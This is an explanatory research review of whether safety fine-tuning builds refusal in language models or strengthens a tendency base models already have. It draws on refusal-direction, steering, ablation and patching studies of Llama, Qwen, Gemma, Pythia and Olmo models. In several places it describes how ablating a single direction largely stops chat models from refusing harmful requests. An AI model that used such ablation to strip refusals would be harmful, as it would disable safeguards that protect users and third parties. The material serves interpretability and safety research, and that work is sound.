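# Does safety fine-tuning create refusal or reveal it? The link between moral judgement and refusal in base and aligned language models

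## Refusal, harm and moral judgement inside a language model

A chat model refuses when it declines a user's request, usually with a stock apology. Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with a poison or a fraud, but researchers disagree about what this training does inside the model. Some think it builds a new refusal mechanism. Others think the model already tended to refuse harmful requests before this training, which strengthens the tendency. An intermediate view is that the model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and training connects that judgement to refusal.

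Almost all the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, because the experiments need access to a model's internals. Most of these models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) points out that a base model given a question is likely to produce another question.

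Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model, also known as a chat or instruct model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies to prompts. In preference optimisation, each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply, and training makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Preference optimisation and RL overlap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes both the older method, in which human comparisons train a separate reward model that supplies the scores for RL, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a reward model.

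This report refers often to Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published its training data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report two details that complicate any comparison of the models before and after safety fine-tuning. First, the developers deliberately included instruction data in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" run after the main pretraining run, so the base model has already seen many requests paired with replies. Second, the instruct model has no stage devoted to safety, and safety prompts are a small share of its fine-tuning data. They make up about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts in its SFT data (5%) and about 27,000 of the 260,000 in its DPO data (10%). RL then runs on general chat, maths and code.

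### Directions

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3) and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to these numbers. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular token and layer for a given input are called activations. Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request.

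A direction is a vector in this space of activations. The usual way to find one is to take two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations over each set, and subtract. For refusal:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

Many experimenters compute a refusal vector by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, as a stand-in for comparing refused requests with answered ones. The two comparisons give almost the same vector in a chat model that refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything else, but they may give different vectors in a base model, which seldom refuses anything.

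As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Refused requests average (3, 1) and answered requests average (1, 1), so their difference, r, is (2, 0). A new request produces the activation (2.5, 4). Its projection on r, the distance it reaches along that direction, is 2.5. Steering adds r to the activation, giving (4.5, 4). Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along r, giving (0, 4). Projection only measures the activation, while steering and ablation are interventions in which the experimenter changes the activation, lets the model continue, and checks whether the output changes.

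Cosine compares two directions by angle and ignores their length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A cosine means very little until it is compared with its null, the range that random directions or shuffled data would produce. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives the chance cosine for two unrelated directions in Olmo 3's full space as 0.012. But just before the model begins its reply, its activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and there one in twenty comparisons between random directions exceeds 0.41. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be far above chance by the first baseline but unremarkable by the second.

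### Testing for a causal link

Even with a good null, a cosine describes geometry. It does not establish that anything in the model depends on anything else. Two perpendicular directions can still stand in a causal relation, if a later layer computes one from the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found something like this. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that surround the message. The cosine between the two was low, around 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in 94% of cases at the most effective layer. (In Llama 2 and Qwen2 the effect was much weaker than that of the refusal direction.)

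High cosines can also be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.977 between the harm and refusal directions at the end of the instruction in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, but discounted the result because he had built both directions from overlapping sets of prompts.

Interchange patching gets closer to the causal question. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter saves a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations carry information about which landmark is in question. The patch cannot locate anything the two prompts share, such as the language and the form of the sentence, because it stays constant.

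The same method works on requests. Reblitz-Richardson gives the example of pairing "Help me plan how to embezzle funds from my employer without getting caught" with a request for help handling the employer's money honestly. Copying activations from the embezzlement run into the honest one tests whether they are sufficient to cause a refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the embezzlement activations are necessary for the refusal. An experimenter can also copy only the component along the harm direction, which is a much more specific test than a full swap.

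A a representation can often be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with OR and AND gates. Suppose a model refuses if it represents the request as harmful *or* if the word "embezzle" appears. Removing only the harm representation then changes nothing, because the word still triggers the refusal. If the model instead needs both, adding only the harm representation to the honest request does nothing. In either case, a careless experimenter could wrongly conclude that the harm representation plays no part in refusal.

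From here on, coupling means that refusal depends causally on the harm representation or the moral judgement, so changing either one while keeping the rest fixed changes the refusal.

### Recognising harm, judging it wrong, refusing

People often conflate refusal, harm and moral judgement, and so do many papers. Here, "recognise" and "judge" are shorthand for facts about activations and outputs, and the claims do not depend on whether a model has a conscience.

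To recognise harm, a model needs only activations that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It could group the embezzlement request with those for malware and poisons, as likely to lead to loss or injury, without judging the person asking. Moral judgement is a verdict on conduct, such as that embezzling is wrong. It also covers acts that have little to do with dangerous requests, such as lying in a job interview or keeping the extra change a cashier handed over by mistake. A model might judge embezzlement correctly when asked about it and still write a plan for it on request. Refusal is the behaviour of declining, and it could occur without either harm recognition or moral judgement. A model that refused every request mentioning an employer's money would refuse to help an honest bookkeeper as well as the embezzler.

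Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that recognising harm and refusing can occur separately in practice. They studied harmful requests that three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had accepted, and harmless requests the models had refused. At the end of the instruction, the models' activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

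They then tried to separate the two causally. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, the correct reply is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed Qwen2 towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harmfulness result is more informative, because refusals also often begin with "No", so steering towards refusal could produce that reply whatever happened to the judgement of harm. Reblitz-Richardson's version of the test gave mixed results. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but an early effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared once he matched the strength of the steering and compared it with random directions.

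Harm and moral judgement overlap only in part. Reblitz-Richardson built a "moral subspace", the span of three directions, from short stories, fables and everyday ethical statements, each contrasted with neutral text. In GPT-OSS, the share of the harm direction inside that subspace was 0.18, well above the chance level of about 0.04 but far below 1. Judgement and conduct can also diverge outside refusal. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 base model already "acts more violating than it judges".

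### Three claims in "refusal is new"

The claim that alignment training creates refusal may mean that training creates the behaviour, the internal feature (the direction that triggers refusal), or the link between moral judgement and refusal. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false. We can illustrate this with three imaginary base models, each sent the embezzlement request before and after post-training.

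In one case, the base model already has a direction that favours declining, and its representation of harm already activates that direction. But its tendency to continue the document is stronger, so it responds to the request with more posts from an imaginary finance forum. Post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant, which lets the existing direction affect the output, and the model declines. Counting refusals would make the change look very large, even though the link between harm and declining existed before post-training.

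Another base model might already decline to help the embezzler because the request is harmful, through many small contributions across its layers. Post-training could then gather these contributions into one compact direction that did not exist before, without changing the reply or the reason for it. An experimenter who compared directions across the two checkpoints would find a new one and might well report a new mechanism.

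In the remaining model, the refusal and the direction behind it both exist before post-training, but the word "embezzle", which often appears near a warning or a rebuke on the web, triggers them. Post-training makes the same direction depend on the harm representation. The reply to our request stays the same, and the difference shows only with other wording. The retrained model declines to help move the company's money quietly into a private account, and it now answers an auditor who asks how people embezzle. Only the link between the harm representation and the refusal direction is new, and neither a refusal count on the original request nor a cosine between the old and new refusal directions would detect it.

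Real models are unlikely to be this tidy, and post-training may change all three at once. Still, a good part of the disagreement comes from comparing a measurement of one with a claim about another.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

A 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues gave the dispute its present shape. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples and others through preference optimisation. In each model, the researchers found a single direction that mediated refusal. Ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing a test set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Ablation hardly changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the drop in refusals was not simply a result of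 general damage to the models.

This is strong evidence about behaviour in finished chat models, because it covers a wide range of model sizes and the intervention can both suppress and induce refusal. It is much less certain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless requests (the stand-in recipe) and selected it for its effect on refusal. They acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. One of their examples suggests this. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous, whereas a pure refusal signal might have produced only an apology. But models learn apologies and safety warnings from the same training examples, so the warning could just be part of the refusal wording they learned.

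Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others, and later studies have reported several. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also checked four of the corresponding base models and reported that the direction was already present.

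## The view that base models already refuse

If base models already refuse harmful requests, safety fine-tuning did not create refusal, though it may have made refusals more common or changed how the model produces them. Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models do not refuse, but an appendix to their 2024 paper contained early evidence to the contrary. A few months later, a group that included one of the same authors counted refusals in base models and found many.

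### The refusal direction in four base models

The appendix asks where the refusal direction comes from. Safety fine-tuning might build it from scratch, or the base model might already have it.

Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base models, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 8B, on a sample of 128 harmful and harmless instructions and recorded each model's activations at the last token. They then computed the cosine between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. This measures how closely the activation for one prompt points along the refusal direction, rather than how closely two directions align.

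In the chat models, harmful instructions gave high cosines and harmless ones gave low cosines, as expected, because the researchers had built the direction to separate these kinds of prompts. The base models showed much the same gap, even though the researchers had not used their activations to find the direction. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

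This is a reasonable inference about the direction's origin. If fine-tuning had encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests along a new direction, the base model's activations would have had no particular relation to it. The base models also received only the instruction and a newline, with no chat template, so the result did not depend on prompting them to act like chatbots.

However, a base model that recognises harm and then answers anyway could produce the same plots. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at the newline right after the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues found that chat models' activations track harm more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues also did not change anything inside the base models to see whether their replies changed. So the results in the appendix fit the intermediate view at least as well as the claim that base models already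 refuse.

### Counting refusals

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether base models refuse. Their short study, *Base LLMs refuse too*, appeared that September on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They wrote that they had been mistaken to think fine-tuning taught models a whole new capability.

They used three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. For comparison, they also ran the chat version of each (Vicuna 7B v1.1 for LLaMA). Every model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and always produced its most probable next token. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

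On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, so the other two base models must also have averaged close to half. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later measured refusal rates of 85% for Qwen's chat version and 98% for Gemma's on a different set of harmful requests.

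The 48% is interesting because the rate on harmless requests is so low. A weak language model might start a reply with "I cannot" for many reasons, and the phrase count would score each as a refusal. But if three models average 3% on harmless requests, no single model can have refused more than about one in ten. Something about the harmful requests made refusals much more likely. It may have been words like "bomb" and "hack", which seldom appear in ordinary requests, rather than the harm itself.

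The exact figure is less reliable. Kissane and colleagues expected the phrase count to miss some refusals because base models word their replies less predictably than chat models. They also warned that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

### Steering base models with a chat model's direction

The case that base models already have refusal machinery rests mainly on a second set of experiments. Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction in each chat model and each base model. They then applied both directions to the base model.

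Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, but it also caused refusals of harmless requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token gave a clearer result in Qwen and Gemma. These base models largely stopped refusing, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two models already used.

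A vector computed in the chat model changes refusals in a base model that never went through chat fine-tuning, so the base model's own layers must already turn that vector into a refusal. This is much better evidence than a cosine similarity. The argument holds even if the "refusal direction" really represents harm. In that case, pushing a base model's activations towards "harmful" makes the model decline, so a link from harm to refusal exists before fine-tuning, contrary to the intermediate view that training adds this link.

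Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength of the added vector but reported no comparison with random vectors of the same strength, so some of the induced refusals could reflect a general disturbance to the model. The ablation result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from only two models.

### LLaMA 1 7B

The remaining model, LLaMA 1 7B, was an exception. Adding a refusal direction induced refusals, as it had in the others, but ablating one did not significantly reduce them. Vicuna, its chat version, stopped refusing when the researchers ablated the direction from Vicuna's own activations, but ablating the direction from the base model had no such effect.

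LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues steered LLaMA with its own direction, it often produced what they called an "incompetent refusal", a response stating that the model does not understand the request or cannot carry it out.

From this they concluded, more modestly, that LLaMA's base model has some means of turning harmful requests into refusals, perhaps through more than one direction, but that fine-tuning seems to have added something different instead of strengthening what was there. They could not say why. LLaMA was the oldest of the three models, and its output was often poor (sometimes it just repeated the instruction), so weaker general ability or older pretraining methods might explain the difference. It was also the only one whose developers had collected the pretraining text before ChatGPT came out.

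### Had the base models read ChatGPT's refusals?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon posted its replies all over the web. Any model pretrained on later text was probably trained on many apologies that begin "As an AI language model". Its refusals might copy behaviour that safety fine-tuning created in another company's model. If so, they would be poor evidence that refusal comes before safety fine-tuning.

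Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 to test this explanation. All of its web text predates ChatGPT's release, and its other sources, such as books and code, make up less than a tenth of its training data and are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. Yet it refused about as often as the other two models on average. Qi and colleagues had already reported refusals by the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022, also before ChatGPT's release. So text from ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, although it could well explain why Qwen and Gemma refuse in such chatbot-like language.

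In the comments on the study, one reader asked whether these were "really pure base models". Another pointed out that the developers of Qwen 2 had mixed instruction data into pretraining, apparently continuing a practice from earlier Qwen models, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Kissane and colleagues had not known this when they published and added it to their limitations.

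Filtering could produce refusals even without any chatbot text. Suppose a web crawl contains ten replies to people asking how to pick a lock, and eight explain while two decline. If a filter removes six of the explanations as unsafe, half of the remaining replies are refusals, and a model trained to predict this text will decline more often. The commenter who suggested filtering as the main cause withdrew the suggestion after thinking about LLaMA 1, but still considered it a plausible reason for the more eloquent refusals of newer base models.

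The sceptic had proposed a test on Pythia, a family of models with openly documented training data. One of the authors tried it on Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels around the request, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the author put Vicuna's system prompt in front, a short introduction that describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers".

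The sceptic said that this changed their mind "somewhat", which seems about right. The 13% is a small but useful result, because Pythia cannot have learned it from ChatGPT. The 100% is harder to interpret. Many of the refusals were of the incompetent kind, where Pythia wrote that it did not understand or could not help, and it often wrote nonsense. The author gave no figure for harmless requests under the same prompt. If Pythia also refused those, such as a request for a soup recipe, then the system prompt had made it refuse in general, largely regardless of harm.

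It is also unclear where Pythia learned to refuse. The sceptic looked for similar refusals in the Pile and found none. One author guessed that the source was ordinary human text, since replies like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online. That would explain the incompetent refusals, but it would also make them weak evidence of moral judgement, because someone who does not know how to build a bomb may decline to explain it even if they don't disapprove of the question.

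### The model or the assistant?

Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% is a problem for the claim that base models have a tendency to refuse, because the weights stayed the same and only a two-sentence description of the speaker changed.

When a base model continues a harmful request followed by the label "Assistant", a good prediction is whatever an assistant would write next, and assistants often decline such requests. Several commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* found the refusals unsurprising for this reason. One added that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous replies from a "henchman".

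The prompts in the main experiment also encouraged this kind of imitation, because all three presented the reply as coming from an assistant. Google's own template for Gemma labels the speaker "model", but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given that template, so the researchers changed the label to "assistant" and added colons. They guarded against a stronger version of the problem by leaving Vicuna's system prompt out of the LLaMA test, to stop the base model from "cheating" with clues in the context. Still, the 48% refusal rate is for base models continuing an assistant's side of a conversation. The study reports no comparable rate for other speakers, such as a henchman, a chemistry teacher or a character in a crime novel.

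Such a comparison would take little effort to run. The experimenter would keep the harmful request fixed, change only the label on the speaker, and count refusals. If the refusal rate barely changed, base models would have something like a disposition to refuse, but if it fell sharply for the henchman, their refusals would depend on which character the text seems to imply.

The second outcome seems more likely, given the Pythia results, but it would not refute the view. To predict that an assistant will decline the bomb request and accept the soup request, a model has to detect some difference between them and connect it to declining. Fine-tuning might then do little more than make the assistant the default speaker, so that the model responds as an assistant without needing a label. That would still be an important change in behaviour, but it would leave most of the mechanism from pretraining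 in place. It would also explain why Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse, since they gave their base models a bare instruction with nothing to indicate that an assistant should reply.

The 2024 evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the study's title. Base models can predict that an assistant will refuse a harmful request, and in at least two of them this prediction depends on a direction that the chat model also uses.

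### Later measurements

Later studies have confirmed that some base models refuse selectively, but found lower refusal rates and less continuity with the chat model. Du and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using "User" and "Assistant" labels and a similar count of refusal phrases. The base model refused 21% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. A version given only supervised fine-tuning refused 99% of the harmful prompts, and Meta's finished instruct model refused 98%.

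They also steered the base model with its own refusal direction. Adding the direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, so this base model can also turn a difference between harmful and harmless prompts into refusals. But ablating it only lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 21% to 17%, a difference of four prompts. In this respect, Llama 3.1 is more like LLaMA 1 than Qwen or Gemma. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the pattern cannot be explained simply by a model being trained before ChatGPT.

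Du and colleagues disagree more directly with the idea that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism. They found that the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the fine-tuned versions, and concluded that post-training changes the direction. Researchers have since also measured a low cosine similarity between base and aligned models in Olmo 3. Kissane and colleagues had mostly applied directions from the chat model to the base model, which works better than the reverse.

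A base model from the Olmo family gives the view even less support. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts and used a separate language model to judge the replies. The base model seldom refused, and ablating its harmful-minus-harmless direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation reduced its refusals.

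The second half of that result is weaker evidence than it seems, because ablation can only remove refusals that occur. A model that hardly ever refuses will show almost no effect, whatever directions it contains. A better test for such a model is to add the direction and see whether refusals appear, as they did in LLaMA 1 and Llama 3.1, but Labunets measured only ablation at this stage. He also pointed out that the checkpoints differ in data, objectives and training history, so the comparison cannot show which part of post-training made the difference. The low refusal rate is still evidence against any claim that base models in general refuse a large share of harmful requests.

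Developers have begun to put refusals into pretraining data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb. The researchers used a language model to rewrite web pages they had classified as seriously harmful into conversations. In each one, a user asks for something harmful, such as malware or help with a fraud, and an assistant declines and briefly explains why. A base model trained on this text should refuse in the voice of an assistant, because the text contains many examples of assistants doing so.

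*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports results for base models whose pretraining data included reflections on safety. In a test of harmful completions, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two models trained with versions of the method. None of these models had gone through supervised fine-tuning. These are not refusal rates, because an attack can also fail when the model changes the subject or writes gibberish. But the drop shows that pretraining data can make a base model safer. A refusal from a recent base model is therefore weak evidence about whether refusal can arise without safety training, unless the developers have published its pretraining data.

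## The view that alignment training builds a new refusal mechanism

Du and colleagues found that the direction that controls refusal in the Llama 3.1 chat model is not easy to recognise in its base model, although it should be if fine-tuning only strengthened a tendency to refuse. In his September 2026 study of Olmo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson argues for the same conclusion in more detail, calling the chat model's refusal direction "a fresh post-training construction" with only a weak forerunner in the base model. Olmo 3's public checkpoints let him follow directions through training, whereas most researchers can compare only the base model and the finished one.

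### The refusal direction during Olmo 3's training

Reblitz-Richardson computed the usual difference in mean activations between 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, at layer 16 of 32 and the template token just before the reply. The direction he found in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction in the instruct model (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.162), so the two were about 81 degrees apart.

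He compares the cosine of 0.155 with the chance value for the full space, 0.012, and with a stricter null from random directions that follow the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. The 95th percentile of that null is 0.070, so the observed cosine is about twice as high. It is still far below 0.50, the threshold he had set for treating a direction as already formed. That threshold is a convention, but the result does not depend on its exact value, because only about 2.4% of the aligned direction's squared length lies along the base direction.

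The much higher null of 0.41 mentioned earlier applies to pairs of random directions within the instruct model, whereas here the two directions come from different models. Fine-tuning changed the direction a great deal under either null, but a weak forerunner in the base model is detectable only under the lower one. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) warns of a related problem with his own methods: a null of this kind can widen until every direction looks typical, and a faulty measurement returns a plausible number instead of an error.

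Noise could also produce a low cosine, since two poor estimates of the same direction may look unrelated. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson split the prompts in half 200 times, computed the direction from each half and compared the results. The reliability was 0.99 in both models, and correcting for the remaining noise only moved the cosine from 0.155 to 0.156, so more prompts of the same kind would hardly change the result. But a direction can be estimated reliably and still have nothing to do with refusal, and this check does not rule that out for the base model.

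He then repeated the comparison at 13 checkpoints from stage 3, the last stage of base-model training. The base direction was still changing during this stage. Its cosine with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, which it had to reach at the last checkpoint because he was comparing the direction with itself. Its cosine with the aligned refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so these changes did not turn it towards the aligned direction.

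This is good evidence against one version of the strengthening view, in which the refusal direction is already taking shape late in pretraining and fine-tuning completes it. It is less informative about where the weak forerunner came from, because Stage 3 comes after midtraining. A checkpoint from before midtraining would help distinguish between what Olmo 3 learned from ordinary web text and what it learned from instruction data.

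### Moral content over the same training

The refusal result is more striking when compared with how the model's moral subspace changed. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral subspace he identified across 25 checkpoints before and after alignment training. By step 1,000, very early in pretraining, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its final pretrained form, and this later reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757. It remained at 0.757 after preference optimisation and stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 during reinforcement learning.

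He concludes that the model learns moral content in pretraining and keeps it, while alignment training builds a new refusal direction. He supports this by comparing 0.999 with 0.155, but these numbers are not directly comparable, because the first measures change during pretraining and the second measures change from the base model to the aligned one. The bottom row of this table gives comparable figures.

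| Cosine between | Moral directions | Harmful-minus-harmless direction |
|---|---|---|
| An early measured checkpoint and the finished base model | 0.869 (step 1,000) | 0.93 (stage 3) |
| The end of pretraining and the finished base model | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| The base model and the aligned model | 0.757 | 0.155 |

In the first two rows, the harmful-minus-harmless direction settles during pretraining, as the moral directions do. They differ only with fine-tuning, which also changed the moral directions. The difference is still large, but 0.757 against 0.155 is a smaller contrast than 0.999 against 0.155.

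The columns also differ in where the activations were read. Reblitz-Richardson averaged activations over the words of each text to find the moral directions, but read the refusal directions at a single template token. A chat model prepares to answer as an assistant at that token, so fine-tuning probably changes what the model does there far more than how it reads an ordinary sentence. Any direction read at that token might therefore look unrelated to its counterpart in the other model. One could check this by finding the direction for a contrast unrelated to safety, such as cooking questions against geography questions, at the same token before and after fine-tuning. If the cosine between those two directions were also about 0.15, the refusal result would be unremarkable.

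Du and colleagues ran a test close to this control in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones, also at the last token of the prompt, and found that post-training hardly changed it. When they tested classifiers on the post-trained models, the accuracy of one using the base model's direction and one using the post-trained model's own direction differed by less than four percentage points on each of six test sets. So post-training does not substantially change every direction at the end of a prompt. The control is imperfect because their prompts gave four worked examples and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE", which a base model can handle without acting as an assistant. But the result makes it less likely that a general change in the model's directions explains the change in refusal.

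The base model's moral content is a separate question. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, distinguished moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy at all the Olmo 3 checkpoints, but a probe can score well by detecting morally loaded words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) had already reported this problem in OLMo 2 1B, where a probe could separate sentences like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" after only 1,000 training steps.

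He therefore wrote harder pairs, in which a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. The action is the same, and neither "protect" nor "humiliate" is enough by itself to determine the moral judgement. Average accuracy on these pairs passed 70% at about step 5,000. In the finished base model, a probe trained on three types of pair was 85% accurate on a fourth type, compared with 60% for a classifier given only the words. This is decent evidence that base models learn moral distinctions that depend on context, although he had not run the harder test across Olmo 3 7B's training. It does not show that those distinctions affect how a base model continues a harmful request.

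### A low-variance direction

As a model reads different texts, its activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Reblitz-Richardson ranked the refusal direction's variance against that of random directions matched to the model's activations. In the instruct model, it ranked at percentile 0.0, with lower variance than essentially all the random directions. The base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction ranked at percentile 37.4, which is unremarkable. The refusal signal in GPT-OSS 20B also had low variance, ranking in the lowest tenth at all four positions he measured.

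He takes this to mean that fine-tuning wrote refusal into a channel that carried little else. That would explain why people can remove refusal from many chat models without damaging their other abilities. However, one of his ablations, at a single layer, did not reduce Olmo 3's refusals overall.

The change from 37.4 to 0.0 is evidence that fine-tuning altered the form of the direction, but low variance is a poor test of whether a direction is new. Reblitz-Richardson also measured a "persona" direction, the difference between text in an assistant's voice and text in a neutral voice. This direction was already in the lowest tenth before any alignment training, at percentile 4.5 in the base model, and fine-tuning moved it up to percentile 13 in the instruct model.

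The finding also fits the earlier hypothetical case in which post-training gathers many small contributions into one compact direction. That direction could be new and have low variance even though the tendency to decline existed before post-training.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much the refusal directions overlap with moral content. The base direction had a projection of 0.33 on the base model's moral subspace, slightly above the null of 0.291 but short of the extra margin he required. The aligned direction had a projection of only 0.14 on the aligned moral subspace, below its null of 0.26. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning moved refusal away from morality, because he also found that this kind of test does not work at the instruct model's last template token. Even genuine moral directions score only 0.40 to 0.47 there, less than the 0.557 that random directions can reach,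 so a low score at that token cannot rule out moral content.

### How refusal examples move activations

The checkpoint evidence shows what changed, but not why training would produce a new direction or why refusals of such different requests would share it. In August 2026, Labunets proposed an explanation based on the first word of the refusals in the training data.

Suppose the model is learning from a harmful request paired with a refusal that begins with "I". Training adjusts the weights so that "I" becomes more likely as the first token of the reply. The gradient gives the change in an activation that would raise the error fastest, and training moves the other way. At the last layer, the gradient for one example is

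g = −w(r) + Σ p(k) w(k)

Here w(r) is the output vector of the correct first token r. The model computes each token's probability by comparing its final activation with that token's output vector. The sum is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probability p(k) that the model currently gives each token. Moving against g therefore pushes the activation towards "I" and away from the tokens the model currently gives high probability.

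If the refusals all begin with "I", then w(r) is the same for a request about poison as for one about fraud, and training on each harmful request pushes the activations in much the same direction. Replies to harmless requests begin in many different ways, so training on them produces no such shared push. Experimenters compute the refusal direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. This difference should therefore grow along the shared direction, even if the model had no refusal direction before training.

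Labunets measures how concentrated the pushes are with the stable rank, which compares the total squared size of a set of vectors with the part along their strongest direction. For the first tokens alone it has a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

If every refusal begins with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4.

To test the idea, he used OLMo 2 1B Instruct and sets of 60 prompts from several safety datasets. For each prompt, he made one tiny update to the weights to make the first token of a refusal more likely, recorded how the activation at the start of the reply moved, and then restored the weights. On average, the activations moved towards refusal along the refusal direction. He repeated this with random English words as targets, and with answers the model gave after he had ablated its refusal direction. Both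 moved the activations the opposite way along roughly the same axis.

The effect was clearest at layer 7 of 16 and only partial at the last layer. At layer 7, the main axis of movement had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven datasets. The stable rank of the movements was between about 1 and 3, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts, and was close to that of the refusal activations.

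This supports the view that training builds the direction, because it shows how ordinary fine-tuning could do so. If the direction comes from imitating refusals, it should appear during supervised fine-tuning, which fits what Labunets found in the released OLMo 2 checkpoints. The base model's direction was different from the final model's, but the direction he measured after supervised fine-tuning was very similar to it and remained so through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

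The gradient result has a serious weakness, however, because Labunets measured the movements in the finished instruct model, where the refusal direction already controls whether a reply opens with an apology. Any small update that makes an apology more likely would probably move activations along that direction, whether fine-tuning or pretraining had built it. A better test would apply the same small updates to the base model and check whether the resulting movements predict the direction that appears after fine-tuning. His derivation also covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of the reply.

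His fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that training data can shape the direction. He fine-tuned separate copies of the instruct model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, depending on the copy. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

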